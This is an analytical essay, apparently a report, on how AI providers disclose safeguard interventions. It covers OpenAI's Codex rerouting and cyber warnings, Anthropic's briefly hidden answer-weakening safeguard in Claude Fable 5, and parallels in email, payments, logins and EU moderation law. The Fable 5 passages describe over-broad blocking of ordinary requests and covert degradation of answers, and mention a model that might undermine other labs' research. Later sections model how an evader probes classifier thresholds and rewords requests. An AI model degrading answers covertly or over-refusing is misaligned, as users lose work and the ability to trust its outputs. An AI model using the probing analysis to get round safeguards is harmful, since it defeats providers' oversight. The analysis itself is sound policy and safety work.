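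API requests could take longer too. A program that times out after a minute might treat the check as an outage and resend the request. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing more time and limiting retries, but a field showing that a check is in progress would be more reliable.

The later version of the help article, which covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, is shorter. In it, OpenAI still explains that a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation, but no longer mentions Luna, checks on whole accounts or the promise about silent switching. The company's troubleshooting page for security professionals does mention a message about routing to a fallback model, so rerouting with a notice still appears to be in use.

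### Proving eligibility

In February 2026, OpenAI told affected Codex users that they could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could apply for a whole team. This gave wrongly flagged developers a clear way to regain access, but they had to hand over identity documents to correct the software's mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme might not suit everyone and said it wanted very few users to need it.

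The programme is now called Daybreak, and its requirements have since become stricter. Individuals need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key. The programme is not available in every region. Organisations apply separately and can receive one of two levels of access, Blue or Red.

OpenAI warns that it may still block, slow or reroute requests from approved users. Developers using the API must also turn on the access for a specific project and ask for it in each request. If a program doesn't ask for it, OpenAI may apply the standard safeguards even though it has approved the organisation. The utility's engineer could then receive a refusal despite having permission to study the malware.

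Access is harder to get through another company's product. OpenAI's help article on GPT-5.6 says companies with managed workspaces can use Trusted Access only for approved internal users and work, and cannot extend it to customers. A vendor with Trusted Access could analyse malware for its own security team but couldn't pass that access on to the water utility.

The verification process can also produce mistakes. A technical problem led OpenAI to remove some individual users from Daybreak Blue. OpenAI apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval. Support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

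### What a flagged developer still isn't told

The signals differ greatly in how much they reveal:

| Signal | What the developer learns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in a Codex log | Another model answered | The reason for the switch |
| Rerouting message | A fallback model answered because of cyber risk | What in the conversation caused it |
| "cyber_policy" error | A cybersecurity safeguard acted | Sometimes, whether it affects one request or all of them |
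| Notice of extra checks | The answer may take longer | Whether earlier activity is responsible |
| "This content can't be shown" | The answer is unavailable | The policy area |
| Warning email | OpenAI suspects cyber abuse | The request that led to the warning |

The warning email gives developers the least information. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, sergeykomlev describes using Codex to build a tool to export customer records from their own application. Codex completed the work, and the warning came about a day later. The developer appealed and explained the project, but the reply didn't identify the prompt at issue, the relevant part of the policy or anything to avoid in future. OpenAI upheld the warning. An OpenAI employee later called the request for clearer information useful feedback but gave no date for a change.

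horiyuko157, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, reports a warning after ordinary work on web pages. An OpenAI employee guessed that an editing tool the developer had built might have resembled misuse, and gave a link for appeals. The employee added that details of the detection might not always be available, even after a review.

Outsiders can't check either account, and OpenAI has reason not to explain exactly which pattern triggered a warning. But giving the date and time of the request would reveal little to an attacker, who already knows what they asked, and would greatly help an honest developer, especially one who had sent hundreds of requests that day.

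OpenAI asks developers for much more detail than it gives them. For problems with Daybreak, support asks for the details it needs for any mistaken block, plus the organisation and project IDs, a short description of the task with any secrets removed, and whether the developer has permission to test the systems involved. A developer with a "cyber_policy" error and good logs can supply all of this in a few minutes, but someone who receives a warning a day later, with no request ID, first has to guess which task to describe.

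## Claude Fable 5: answers weakened without telling the user

In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted Codex requests to another model, and a suspicious user could find that model's name in the logs. Four months later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that left no such trace. If a request seemed to be about building a leading AI model, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made the answer worse. People outside the company knew about this only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the model's safety report. The company gave up the secrecy the next evening.

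### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The disclosure was on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

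The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's three examples were the software that supplies text to a new model in the first stage of its training, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. When a safeguard for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation intervened, users would see that Claude Opus 4.8 had taken over, but when the frontier development safeguard intervened, Claude Fable 5 would keep answering and users would get no notice.

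Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical safeguard would also affect companies willing to break that rule.

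The card named three methods as examples. *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model, perhaps by adding an instruction, while the user's screen still shows the original question. *Steering vectors* are lists of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity as it writes, to push its answers in a chosen direction. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights that change the model's behaviour, and the provider can apply them to only some requests. All three can produce fluent text of normal length from the model the customer asked for, so a developer who had learned from the Codex episode to compare model names would have found nothing wrong.

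Such methods can be hard to control. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which the company treated as a possible sign of distress. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Some early reports misstated this estimate. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), which gave Willison's post its title, put the figure at 0.03 percent of developers. The difference matters because a small share of all traffic can be a large share of one customer's. If the affected organisations sent 0.1 percent of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected 30 percent of their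 requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1 percent of the traffic, the share would have been 3 percent.

### What the critics objected to

The backlash began within hours. Some critics objected mainly to the restriction itself, and their objections would apply equally if everyone could see it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was reserving its best model for its own frontier research, which increased the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the restrictions would slow research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

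Others objected to the secrecy, including Ready, who runs a small travel company and trains some of its AI components, such as one that ranks search results. This work has a lot in common with what AI laboratories do, and Anthropic had not drawn a clear line between the two. If Claude gave bad advice, Ready would not know whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

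The water utility could have had the same trouble. Its engineer's question about malware would have led to a visible switch because it concerns cybersecurity. But if the utility had also wanted to train its own small model to recognise unusual network traffic, and Anthropic's safeguard had wrongly classified this as frontier development, Claude might have supplied training code that ran without errors but produced a mediocre detector. The engineer would probably have blamed the data for the poor results.

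Understanding AI reports that researchers who test models also worried that hidden limits would distort their measurements. Anthropic's own results show how a visible safeguard makes scores easier to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88 percent. Anthropic could report that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials had hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which helps explain the gap. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and might have concluded that the model was worse at coding.

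Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". This uses the term loosely, since Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose. But the secrecy interfered with one way of catching a model that really is misaligned. In the system card, Anthropic considers the risk that the model might undermine research at other AI companies on its own initiative. It thinks this is unlikely and expects that those companies would probably notice serious attempts, partly through "clumsy or inexplicable actions". In June, a company that noticed such actions could not have known whether the model was misbehaving or a safeguard was working as Anthropic intended.

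Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and was concerned about its effect on the cause of AI safety. He wrote that it strengthened the view that laboratories use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic had made this criticism easy, because the only safeguard it hid was also the one that protected it from competitors.

### The reversal

Late on Wednesday evening, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in a statement to Wired. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints the statement and a longer explanation from the company's developer account. Starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The "frontier_llm" category in Claude's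 API comes from this change.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and listed the changes at the front. In the list, Anthropic states that the safeguard now triggers a fallback and that the card had described an "initial version", but not that the initial version was hidden from users. Anthropic also removed the traffic estimate. A section on the model's welfare still describes the first version as involving "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". An auditor who has only the revised card can therefore tell that Anthropic replaced the safeguard, but needs the quotations by Willison and others to learn why people had objected.

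The announcement was about future requests. It did not mention the answers that Fable 5 had already weakened or give customers a way to identify them. If the utility's engineer had written training code with Fable 5 on the Tuesday, they would have had to check all of it to be safe.

On the day of the release, Interconnects asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier for AI research, as it did for biology. After the reversal, it credited the company with a quick change that addressed a key concern, but said the change did not fully restore trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

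### Anthropic's argument for secrecy

Anthropic explained that it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely. It gave several reasons for hiding this one safeguard. Each is worth examining separately, because another company could make the same argument for a more popular cause than protecting a lead in AI.

Any safeguard that tells people when it acts can be probed, but so can a hidden one, because a weakened answer is worse than a normal one and a capable customer may notice. Anthropic had also published that the safeguard existed and roughly what subject it covered, so a rival knew to look for it. Ordinary customers had reason to be suspicious but too little information to do anything about it.

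*A safeguard that people can probe must be robust.* A classifier is more robust if it also blocks requests that resemble the dangerous ones, so that slightly rewording a dangerous request doesn't get it through. This blocks some innocent questions too. The Understanding AI article reports that the question "What is protein?", put to Fable 5 the day after the release, was moved to a weaker model. However, a provider can also slow probing by means other than the classifier, without concealing anything from the user, as Anthropic now does with account limits and charges for some refusals.

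The time needed to make a visible safeguard robust can't have been the whole obstacle, because Anthropic promised a visible version within the week. It could move quickly because it accepted more mistakes. In the revised card, Anthropic writes that it put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first to launch sooner, and that it would work on their precision afterwards. The choice in June was therefore between a hidden safeguard and a visible one that blocked too much.

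The published figures are consistent with the claim that hidden safeguards can be narrower, with fewer false positives. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect 0.03 percent of traffic. In its launch announcement, quoted by Interconnects, it reported that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, so the visible safeguards may have acted in several percent of sessions. The comparison is rough because one figure counts traffic and the other counts sessions, and because far more people ask about biology and computer security than about training a frontier model. The share of traffic affected by the visible replacement would be a much better test, but Anthropic has not published it.

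Later events suggest that the advantage was temporary at best. By September, Anthropic was charging for "frontier_llm" refusals, saying it had measured few false positives in that category. If that is correct, a visible safeguard became precise within about three months.

The claim of "very few false positives" is also hard to verify. The 0.03 percent covers every expected intervention, right or wrong, so it isn't an error rate. Anthropic could have had staff review a sample of flagged requests, but a reviewer who sees only a prompt about a training pipeline may not be able to tell a travel company from a laboratory. Customers know what they are building, but they can't contest or count false positives they don't know about.

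Anthropic's argument also relied on an unstated assumption that fewer false positives mean less harm. That depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly stops 300 of every million requests, and each person loses ten minutes reading the notice and getting an answer from another model, for a total of 50 hours. A hidden safeguard with a tenth as many false positives would wrongly weaken 30 answers. If each led to two hours of searching for a fault that isn't there, the total would be 60 hours. With these invented figures, the hidden safeguard would have to make fewer than a twelfth as many mistakes to waste less time. The totals leave out people whose answers were untouched but who, like Ready, could no longer rely on them.

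### How much a response gives away

Information theory offers a way to test the premise about probing. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A response that can take *k* distinguishable forms carries at most log₂(*k*) bits. If a system can only answer or block, each response carries at most 1 bit. Claude's API has seven possible responses: an ordinary answer, a refusal in any of five named categories, and a refusal with no category. Since log₂(7) is about 2.8, the categories appear to almost triple what someone probing the safeguard can learn from each response.

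They add much less in practice, because the maximum assumes that all seven forms are equally likely. Someone who asks about malware already expects any refusal to be labeled "cyber". Suppose half of this person's requests are refused, 95 percent of those refusals have that label, and the rest are spread evenly over the other five possibilities. The label on a refusal then provides about 0.4 bits. Averaged over all requests, including those answered, it adds 0.2 bits, for a total of 1.2 bits.

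Even those 0.2 bits are mostly about which classifier acted, while an evader wants to know where that classifier's line is. If 1,024 versions of a request were ordered from mildest to most blatant, with the line somewhere among them, an evader who learned only whether each version was blocked could halve the range each time and find the line in ten requests. With 1.2 bits per response, the search would still take at least nine. Real searches take longer because real requests can't be ordered so neatly, but knowing the category makes little difference to them either, so hiding it from an honest user would protect almost nothing.

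Hiding the block itself makes a bigger difference, because the evader then has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the safeguard acted. If the evader judges correctly with probability *p*, and is equally likely to err in either direction, a response carries at most

*1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)* bits.

| How often the evader judges correctly | Bits per response, at most | Requests needed, compared with a visible block |
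|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | The same |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | About 2 times as many |
| 75% of the time | 0.19 | About 5 times as many |
| 60% of the time | 0.03 | About 34 times as many |
| 50% of the time | 0 | No number is enough |

Anthropic's first premise is therefore correct: secrecy does slow probing. The size of the slowdown depends on how well the evader can tell a weakened answer from a normal one. A subtle safeguard is harder to detect, but it also weakens the answer less, so a rival loses less by failing to notice it. A rival laboratory is also hard to fool for long, since it measures the results of its experiments anyway. If it could correctly judge whether an answer had been weakened three times out of four, secrecy would multiply its work by about five. A provider could get a similar slowdown from tighter rate limits on suspicious accounts.

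The same uncertainty is much worse for an honest user. Suppose the utility's engineer is as good at spotting weakened answers as that laboratory and is right three times out of four. Anthropic's estimate implies 300 weakened answers in a million ordinary requests, and people like the engineer would correctly suspect 225 of them. They would also wrongly suspect a quarter of the other 999,700 answers, or almost 250,000. Only about 1 in 1,100 suspicions would be right. Even in an organisation where the safeguard affected 3 percent of requests, more than nine in ten suspicions would be wrong.

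The evader does better because they can choose requests close to the safeguard's threshold, where about half the answers are weakened, and repeat the test as often as necessary. An engineer who needs one piece of code asks once. The secrecy therefore makes a persistent evader send some extra requests, but it leaves an honest user with almost no chance of finding out that an answer was weakened.

### When it pays to keep a rule secret

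Computer scientists have studied a more general form of this problem, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models it as a game between two players. The first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second knows the rule and changes what it measures about them whenever acceptance is worth more than the effort. The first player should therefore choose a rule that still sorts people correctly after they adjust to it. For example, if applicants can easily add ten points to their score, the first player can raise the pass mark by ten.

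A small example shows what secrecy adds. Suppose a safeguard scores each request from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles frontier development, and stops any request that reaches a certain limit. Rewording can lower a score by up to 15 points, and a bigger disguise isn't worth the trouble. There are 1,040 requests:

- 900 are ordinary and score 30.
- 100 are ordinary but technical, like Ready's, and score 50.
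- 20 come from a rival laboratory and score 65.
- 20 more come from the rival and score 90.

Assume that people reword their requests only if they know the limit and can get below it.

| Limit | Who knows it | Rival's requests that succeed | Ordinary requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Everyone | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | Only the provider | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Everyone | 0 | 0, but 100 people have to reword |
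| 50 | Only the provider | 0 | 100 |

With a public limit of 60, the rival rewords the requests that score 65 until they score 59, and they get through. If the limit is secret, the rival doesn't know what score to aim for, and the safeguard stops all of those requests without affecting anyone else. Anthropic was hoping for this result, but it lasts only until the rival works out the limit and 20 requests succeed again.

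The limit of 50 is robust in Anthropic's sense. The rival can know exactly where it is and still fail, because 15 points of disguise lower a score of 65 only to 50. Secrecy therefore gains the provider nothing here, and it does a lot of harm to the 100 people with technical but ordinary requests. They could have reworded their requests to score one point lower, but they don't know that they need to.

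*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of failure. In its model, people don't know the rule, so they estimate it from examples of past decisions and adjust to their estimate. The *price of opacity* is the rule's error rate when people respond to such estimates, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. In the example, keeping the limit of 50 secret raises the number of errors from 0 to 100. The researchers show that the price is certain to be positive if the number of people who get a different result because they misjudged the rule is large enough relative to the number of errors the rule would make if it were public. In that case, publishing the rule is in the owner's own interest.

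Together, the two halves of the table suggest when secrecy helps. It can help the owner of a narrow rule that would fail if people understood it, but only until they do. It backfires when the rule is already strict enough to withstand gaming, because the people left guessing are then mostly those the rule was meant to accept.

The example makes a secret limit of 60 look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the safeguard scores every request correctly. If the safeguard mistakenly scored one of Ready's requests 70, a visible block would at least prompt Ready to try another model or use the feedback button. The example also assumes that rewording is easy, but users of a real classifier don't know their score or what would lower it.

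A bank may keep its formula for credit scores secret, but it tells applicants whether they got the loan. In June, Anthropic described Fable 5's rule in general terms but hid the individual decisions. Hiding the decisions protects a narrow rule better than ordinary secrecy does, because the rival has no reliable examples to learn from. For the same reason, honest users can't find a strict limit by trial and error, as they could if they were told about each block.

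### Decoy answers

AI security researchers have explored going further than weakening an answer, by giving people who attack a model's safeguards a decoy that looks like the result of a successful attack but is useless for causing harm. The attacker, or the program running the attack, then stops searching because the attack seems to have succeeded. The idea is similar to honeypots, fake systems that network defenders have long used to keep intruders busy and watch them.

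A decoy can frustrate probing more than a block does, because a convincing decoy leads the attacker to believe that a failed attack worked. Automated attacks that judge success by how an answer looks are especially easy to mislead. A human expert who tries to use the answer will discover sooner that it is a decoy.

An honest person who receives a decoy by mistake is worse off than one who receives a vague answer. The utility's agent might get a fluent description of the malware with invented network addresses, then write a rule that blocks harmless computers and leaves the malware's real ones reachable. A single classifier score is far too weak a reason to take that risk. A decoy is easier to justify for an account that has already sent thousands of variations on the same attack, if a person has reviewed the evidence and the provider records every decoy it sends.

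Anthropic described its hidden safeguard as limiting the model's effectiveness, not as a decoy. This suggests that the model gave less help rather than false information. A customer whose training script worked badly could not have told which had happened.

### Telling customers afterwards

A provider that wants to slow down probing could delay the notice instead of removing it. Suppose Anthropic had sent each organisation a monthly count of the answers it had weakened. For a customer with 1,000 requests, the count has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit per request. A visible block carries up to 1 bit per request. An organisation with a surprising count could contact support, show what it was building and ask which answers to redo. Someone trying to evade the safeguard could collect more information by opening many accounts, but would have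 to wait a month for each result.

A delayed notice is also less useful to the customer. If the utility had started using its traffic detector on the 10th and received the count on the 30th, it would have relied on a detector built from weakened code for almost three weeks. With the visible fallback that Anthropic eventually chose, the engineer would have received the notice before training began, and Opus 4.8 could probably have written the code.

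## Email, card payments and blocked web pages: how much reason to give

Mail servers, card processors and login forms all reject honest people by mistake, and their designers have had decades to work out what to tell those people. The designers usually treat telling someone that a request failed as a separate decision from telling them why. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 concealed both the failure and the reason for it.

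### Email: reject, bounce or drop

When the utility's engineer emails a supplier, the utility's mail server sends the message to the supplier's server using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The supplier's server answers each step with a three-digit number. A first digit of 2 means success, 4 a temporary failure and 5 a permanent one.

If the supplier's spam filter flags the message while the servers are still connected, the supplier's server can reject it with a code such as 550. The utility's server still has the message and can notify the engineer that it didn't arrive. Once the supplier's server has replied "250 OK", however, it is responsible for the message. *RFC 5321 SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for the protocol, requires a server that accepts a message and then can't deliver it to send a failure notice, or bounce, to the return address.

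A server can also accept a message and delete it without telling anyone. Klensin concedes that the standard permits this in practice but calls it "extremely dangerous", because people expect mail to be either delivered or returned. Under the standard, operators should consider it only when they are very confident that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), the planned successor to the 2008 standard, keeps the warning and extends the exception to messages that "pose a significant risk".

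Silence is the default in one case, when a mail server finds hostile content in a message. The server should not send a bounce unless it is confident that the notice will be useful. Senders can easily forge a return address, so the bounce might go to someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

An AI system's API sends its response over the same connection as the request, so a notice of a block can't go to a stranger whose address was forged, and that reason for silence doesn't apply. The test of very high confidence still applies, and Fable 5's hidden safeguard would probably have failed it, since it is rarely clear from a prompt about training a model who is asking.

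A weakened answer is also harder to notice than a deleted email, because the engineer will eventually phone if the supplier never replies. Silent degradation in email would mean a server rewriting the engineer's order before passing it on, and Klensin doesn't allow an intermediate server even to fill in a missing date.

### Status codes for software and people

The three-digit codes turned out to be too coarse. Vaudreuil (2003), in *Enhanced Mail System Status Codes*, counted only about twelve that were useful in delivery reports, each covering several different errors. Vaudreuil's solution was a second code with three parts. An invented rejection might look like this:

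```
550 5.7.1 Message refused by our content policy (SP-204)
```

In "5.7.1", the 5 means a permanent failure, the 7 means a security or policy matter, and the 1 means the sender isn't authorised to send to this destination, a category that can include filtering. The text is for people and often contains a link or a provider's own code, such as the SP-204 here. Word to the Wise's *Your bounce classification is a bit rubbish* (2024) notes that many large mailbox providers publish lists of their rejection messages and what they mean.

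Software can use an email code even if it doesn't recognise every part. Every program must recognise the first number, and one that doesn't recognise the third can still report a policy problem. Claude's API similarly gives a stop reason that identifies a refusal and a category that narrows it down. But the first number of an email code also indicates whether sending the same message later might work. An agent needs this information, and Claude's stop reason doesn't provide it.

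Vaudreuil also lets a server use "5.7.0" when its security policy prevents it from describing the problem further. The sender then learns that a security rule was responsible but not which one. An AI provider that thinks even naming the policy area would reveal too much could likewise report only that a safeguard stepped in, which would be much better for an agent than a generic error.

Mail operators also share a public list of codes, IANA's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Enhanced Status Codes Registry* (2008), while AI providers each define their own. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, recommend that receiving servers send the enhanced codes, because sending systems can turn them into detailed messages in the user's own language. They describe support for the codes as wide but not universal, 23 years after Vaudreuil's standard,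 so a shared list for AI providers would also take time to spread.

### Asking the sender to come back later

Some mail servers test unfamiliar senders with a temporary failure, a practice called *greylisting*. The server refuses the message with a code in the 400s, as if it were busy. An ordinary mail server keeps the message and tries again, but much of the software that sends spam moves on to the next address, because spammers care more about volume than about any single delivery.

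Kucherawy and Crocker (2012), in *Email Greylisting*, recommend accepting a retry that arrives between one minute and 24 hours after the first attempt, then letting further mail from that source through. They write that a sending server isn't "entitled to know" why it received a temporary failure. The generic error does little harm because the sender should retry whatever the cause. But an AI agent needs to know the cause, because it shouldn't treat a block like an outage.

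Operators disagree about whether to mention greylisting in the text of the reply. One example reply, in the IETF's *SMTP Service Extension for Greylisting Operations*, includes the words "Temporary greylist rejection" and gives a retry time of three minutes. Some implementers fear that such a hint helps spammers time their next attempt. Others doubt that spam software will use it and think its most likely readers are legitimate senders wondering where their mail went. Kucherawy and Crocker make no recommendation on whether to include it.

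Greylisting has its own false positives. Some legitimate servers wait an hour or more before retrying, and a few never retry. A large organisation may retry from a different machine, which the receiving server treats as another unknown sender. Kucherawy and Crocker therefore recommend exempting known senders and users who have logged in, and being cautious where mail is urgent.

The test would work badly for AI requests, because someone probing a safeguard is more willing to retry than an engineer trying to contain an infection. Delays could still slow down someone who probes from hundreds of new accounts. A provider that used delays this way would need to exempt established customers, or the utility might wait all night for an answer it needed at 02:14.

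### One declined card payment

Suppose the engineer orders a replacement computer with the utility's payment card. A colleague had reported the card stolen, later found it in a drawer and put it back without telling anyone. The merchant uses Stripe, a company that processes card payments. The bank that issued the card declines the payment, and each party learns something different:

| Party | What it learns | What it does next |
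|---|---|---|
| Bank | The card was reported stolen | Declines the payment with code 43, for a stolen card |
| Stripe | The bank's code | Gives the merchant the decline code "stolen_card" |
| Merchant | The decline code, and possibly advice not to retry | Shows the customer a generic message |
| Engineer | The card was declined | Uses another card or calls the bank |

The merchant's program receives the error "card_declined" and a more specific decline code. According to Stripe's *Error handling*, errors also include a request ID and a link to detailed logs, so the merchant has a record to check if the engineer complains.

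Stripe tells merchants not to give customers the specific reason for a decline when a card is lost or stolen, when Stripe suspects fraud, or when the payment matches the merchant's own block list. The customer should see the same message as for a "generic_decline". Stripe doesn't explain this rule, but the likely reason is that the person at the checkout may be a thief. A thief who learns that the card has been reported stolen will switch to another card, and one who learns that the payment looked fraudulent may try a smaller amount.

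Customers get a specific reason for ordinary mistakes, such as an expired card or an incorrect security code. Saying that the code is wrong could help a thief who has a card number and is guessing the code. But honest customers often mistype it, and other limits on guessing make it safer to be specific. Stripe's *Card declines* says that card networks restrict repeated attempts at the same charge, and that banks may treat extra retries as a sign of fraud.

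Often even the merchant doesn't learn why a bank declined a card payment. Banks label most declines as generic, and they use code 05, "do not honour", for refusals where they give no specific cause. For privacy and security reasons, they discuss the details only with the cardholder.

The generic message can also send people to the wrong place. Stripe uses "generic_decline" both for unexplained declines and for payments that its own fraud tools blocked, and in either case the recommended next step is to contact the bank. If Stripe blocked the payment by mistake, the bank may not know why it failed. A customer on a merchant's block list gets the same message, although only the merchant can remove the entry.

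AI providers could copy Stripe's *advice codes*, which give the merchant a next step without necessarily revealing why the payment failed. One means "do not try again", another means "try again later", and a third means the merchant should confirm the card details. An agent that received "do not try again" for its malware question could leave the step open and wake the engineer without knowing anything about the classifier.

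The comparison with card payments no longer holds once the engineer phones the bank. The bank already has the utility as a customer, and it can check who is calling and replace the card. A person blocked by an AI safeguard has no independent institution that can vouch for them. The verification programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, but the company that blocked the request also decides who qualifies.

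Stripe can usually assume that the merchant isn't the person using a stolen card, so it can tell the merchant the real reason a payment failed. An AI provider can't safely assume that a developer isn't trying to evade its safeguards, because such people can register as developers too.

### One message for a wrong name and a wrong password

Login forms hide why a login failed, even for ordinary mistakes. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, recommends the same message whether the password is wrong, the account doesn't exist or the account is locked: "Login failed; Invalid user ID or password."

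Separate messages for an unknown username and a wrong password would let an attacker find the username first and then the password. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible usernames and 1,000 possible passwords, and only one combination works. With separate messages, the attacker needs at most 1,000 attempts to find the username and about 1,000 more to find the password. With a single message, the attacker may have to try all 1,000,000 combinations. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, says the difference between the messages gives away half of the credentials.

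Identical login error messages don't hide whether a username exists if other parts of the response differ. If a program checks the password only when it finds a matching username, it will reject an unknown username faster, and an attacker can measure the difference. OWASP recommends doing the password calculation every time. It also warns that different HTTP status codes can reveal the same information.

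This protection makes logging in harder for honest users. If the utility has locked the engineer's account, the engineer may keep retyping a correct password during an emergency. OWASP acknowledges that generic messages confuse people and may drive some of them away, so it lets developers decide according to how critical the application is. Where a form needs to be more helpful, they can use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated guessing.

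Password recovery pages offer a neater compromise by telling everyone that a reset email will arrive if the address is in the database. Only someone who controls the mailbox finds out whether the account exists. An AI provider could likewise show an employee a brief notice and send the details to the company's administrator. This would help the utility, but an attacker may be the administrator of their own account and so receive the details.

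The login rule gives some reason to hide which safeguard acted when a request has to pass several, but little reason to hide the policy area of an AI block, which an evader can usually guess. An evader who knows whether the input or output classifier caused the block can work on one at a time, just as an attacker finds the username before the password. A field that identifies the stage gives the evader this advantage, but it also helps an honest agent decide whether to retry. Leaving it out may not achieve much, because timing can reveal the stage here too. A provider can block a question almost immediately but can't block an answer until the model has started writing.

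### Web pages blocked by law

*An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) defines code 451 for cases where a server denies access because of a legal demand and the blocker is willing to explain the block. The response should identify who made the demand, which law applies, and which people and material it covers.

The organisation blocking a page may not be the one that runs the website. It could be an internet provider, a caching service or the operator of a DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. A separate line in the response identifies it:

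```
HTTP/1.1 451 Unavailable For Legal Reasons
Link: <https://isp.example.net/blocking>; rel="blocked-by"
```

The "blocked-by" link identifies only the organisation that carries out the block. If a court ordered an internet provider to block a page, the link would identify the provider, and the explanation would name the court. A reader could then contact the provider if they think it blocked the wrong page, and would know which court issued the order if they object to it.

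AI services need a field like "blocked-by" that names the application, gateway or provider responsible for a block. With such a field, the developer on OpenAI's forum who searched the logs of three systems for the source of a 403 error could have found it at once. The field would reveal nothing about a classifier's threshold, although it would help an evader a little if it distinguished between safeguards inside the same company. Providers would need a new field because the registered meaning of "blocked-by" covers only legal demands, and most AI safeguards enforce a company's own policy.

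A full explanation is also safer for a blocked web page than for a blocked prompt. The page stays blocked however the request is worded, so knowing the law behind the block doesn't help anyone get past it by rewording. Bray acknowledges that people can get around the block in other ways, such as by using a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from elsewhere. Rewording a prompt may be enough to get it past an AI classifier, so a provider has more reason to name only the policy area.

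Bray warns that some authorities may order a block and also demand that it stay secret, so the absence of a 451 code doesn't prove that no government intervened. An AI provider under such an order might be unable to return an honest policy code, even if it had designed a good one.

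## Removed and hidden posts: what moderation notices achieve

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, requires social networks to tell users when they remove or hide a post and to explain why. Mail operators and card companies, by contrast, largely decide for themselves how much to tell the people they turn away. Researchers have also studied millions of removed posts, which gives some evidence on whether explanations change what users do next.

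### What a notice has to contain

Article 17 of the Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A provider must send the user a *statement of reasons* when it restricts them because it considers their content illegal or contrary to its terms. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers four kinds of restriction:

- removing, blocking or demoting particular content, or limiting its visibility in some other way
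- stopping or limiting payments
- suspending or ending all or part of the service
- suspending or closing the account

The statement is due by the date the restriction starts. Suppose the utility's engineer posts a warning about the malware on a social network, with some of its code, and the network hides the post. An adequate statement might read:

> We have hidden your post of 3 March from search results throughout the EU for 30 days. Our automated system found a working malicious script in it. Nobody had reported the post. Section 4.2 of our terms bans sharing malware that readers could run, and your script was complete. You can complain to us, take the dispute to an out-of-court body, or go to court.

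This invented notice covers the required points: the restriction, its area and duration, the facts, the use of automation, the contractual ground and why it applies, and the means of redress. If the network thought the post was illegal, it would have to cite the law instead. The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible and must allow the user to seek redress effectively. The engineer learns from this notice that the complete script was the problem and could repost the warning without it.

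How precise a statement must be is debatable. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint against YouTube that a platform must tailor the explanation to the case and identify which aspect of the content it objects to. GFF is a campaign group, but its reading closely follows the wording of the article.

The Act also gives users a right to appeal. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they can't leave the outcome to software alone. A user can also go to a certified dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind either side.

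### A public database of reasons

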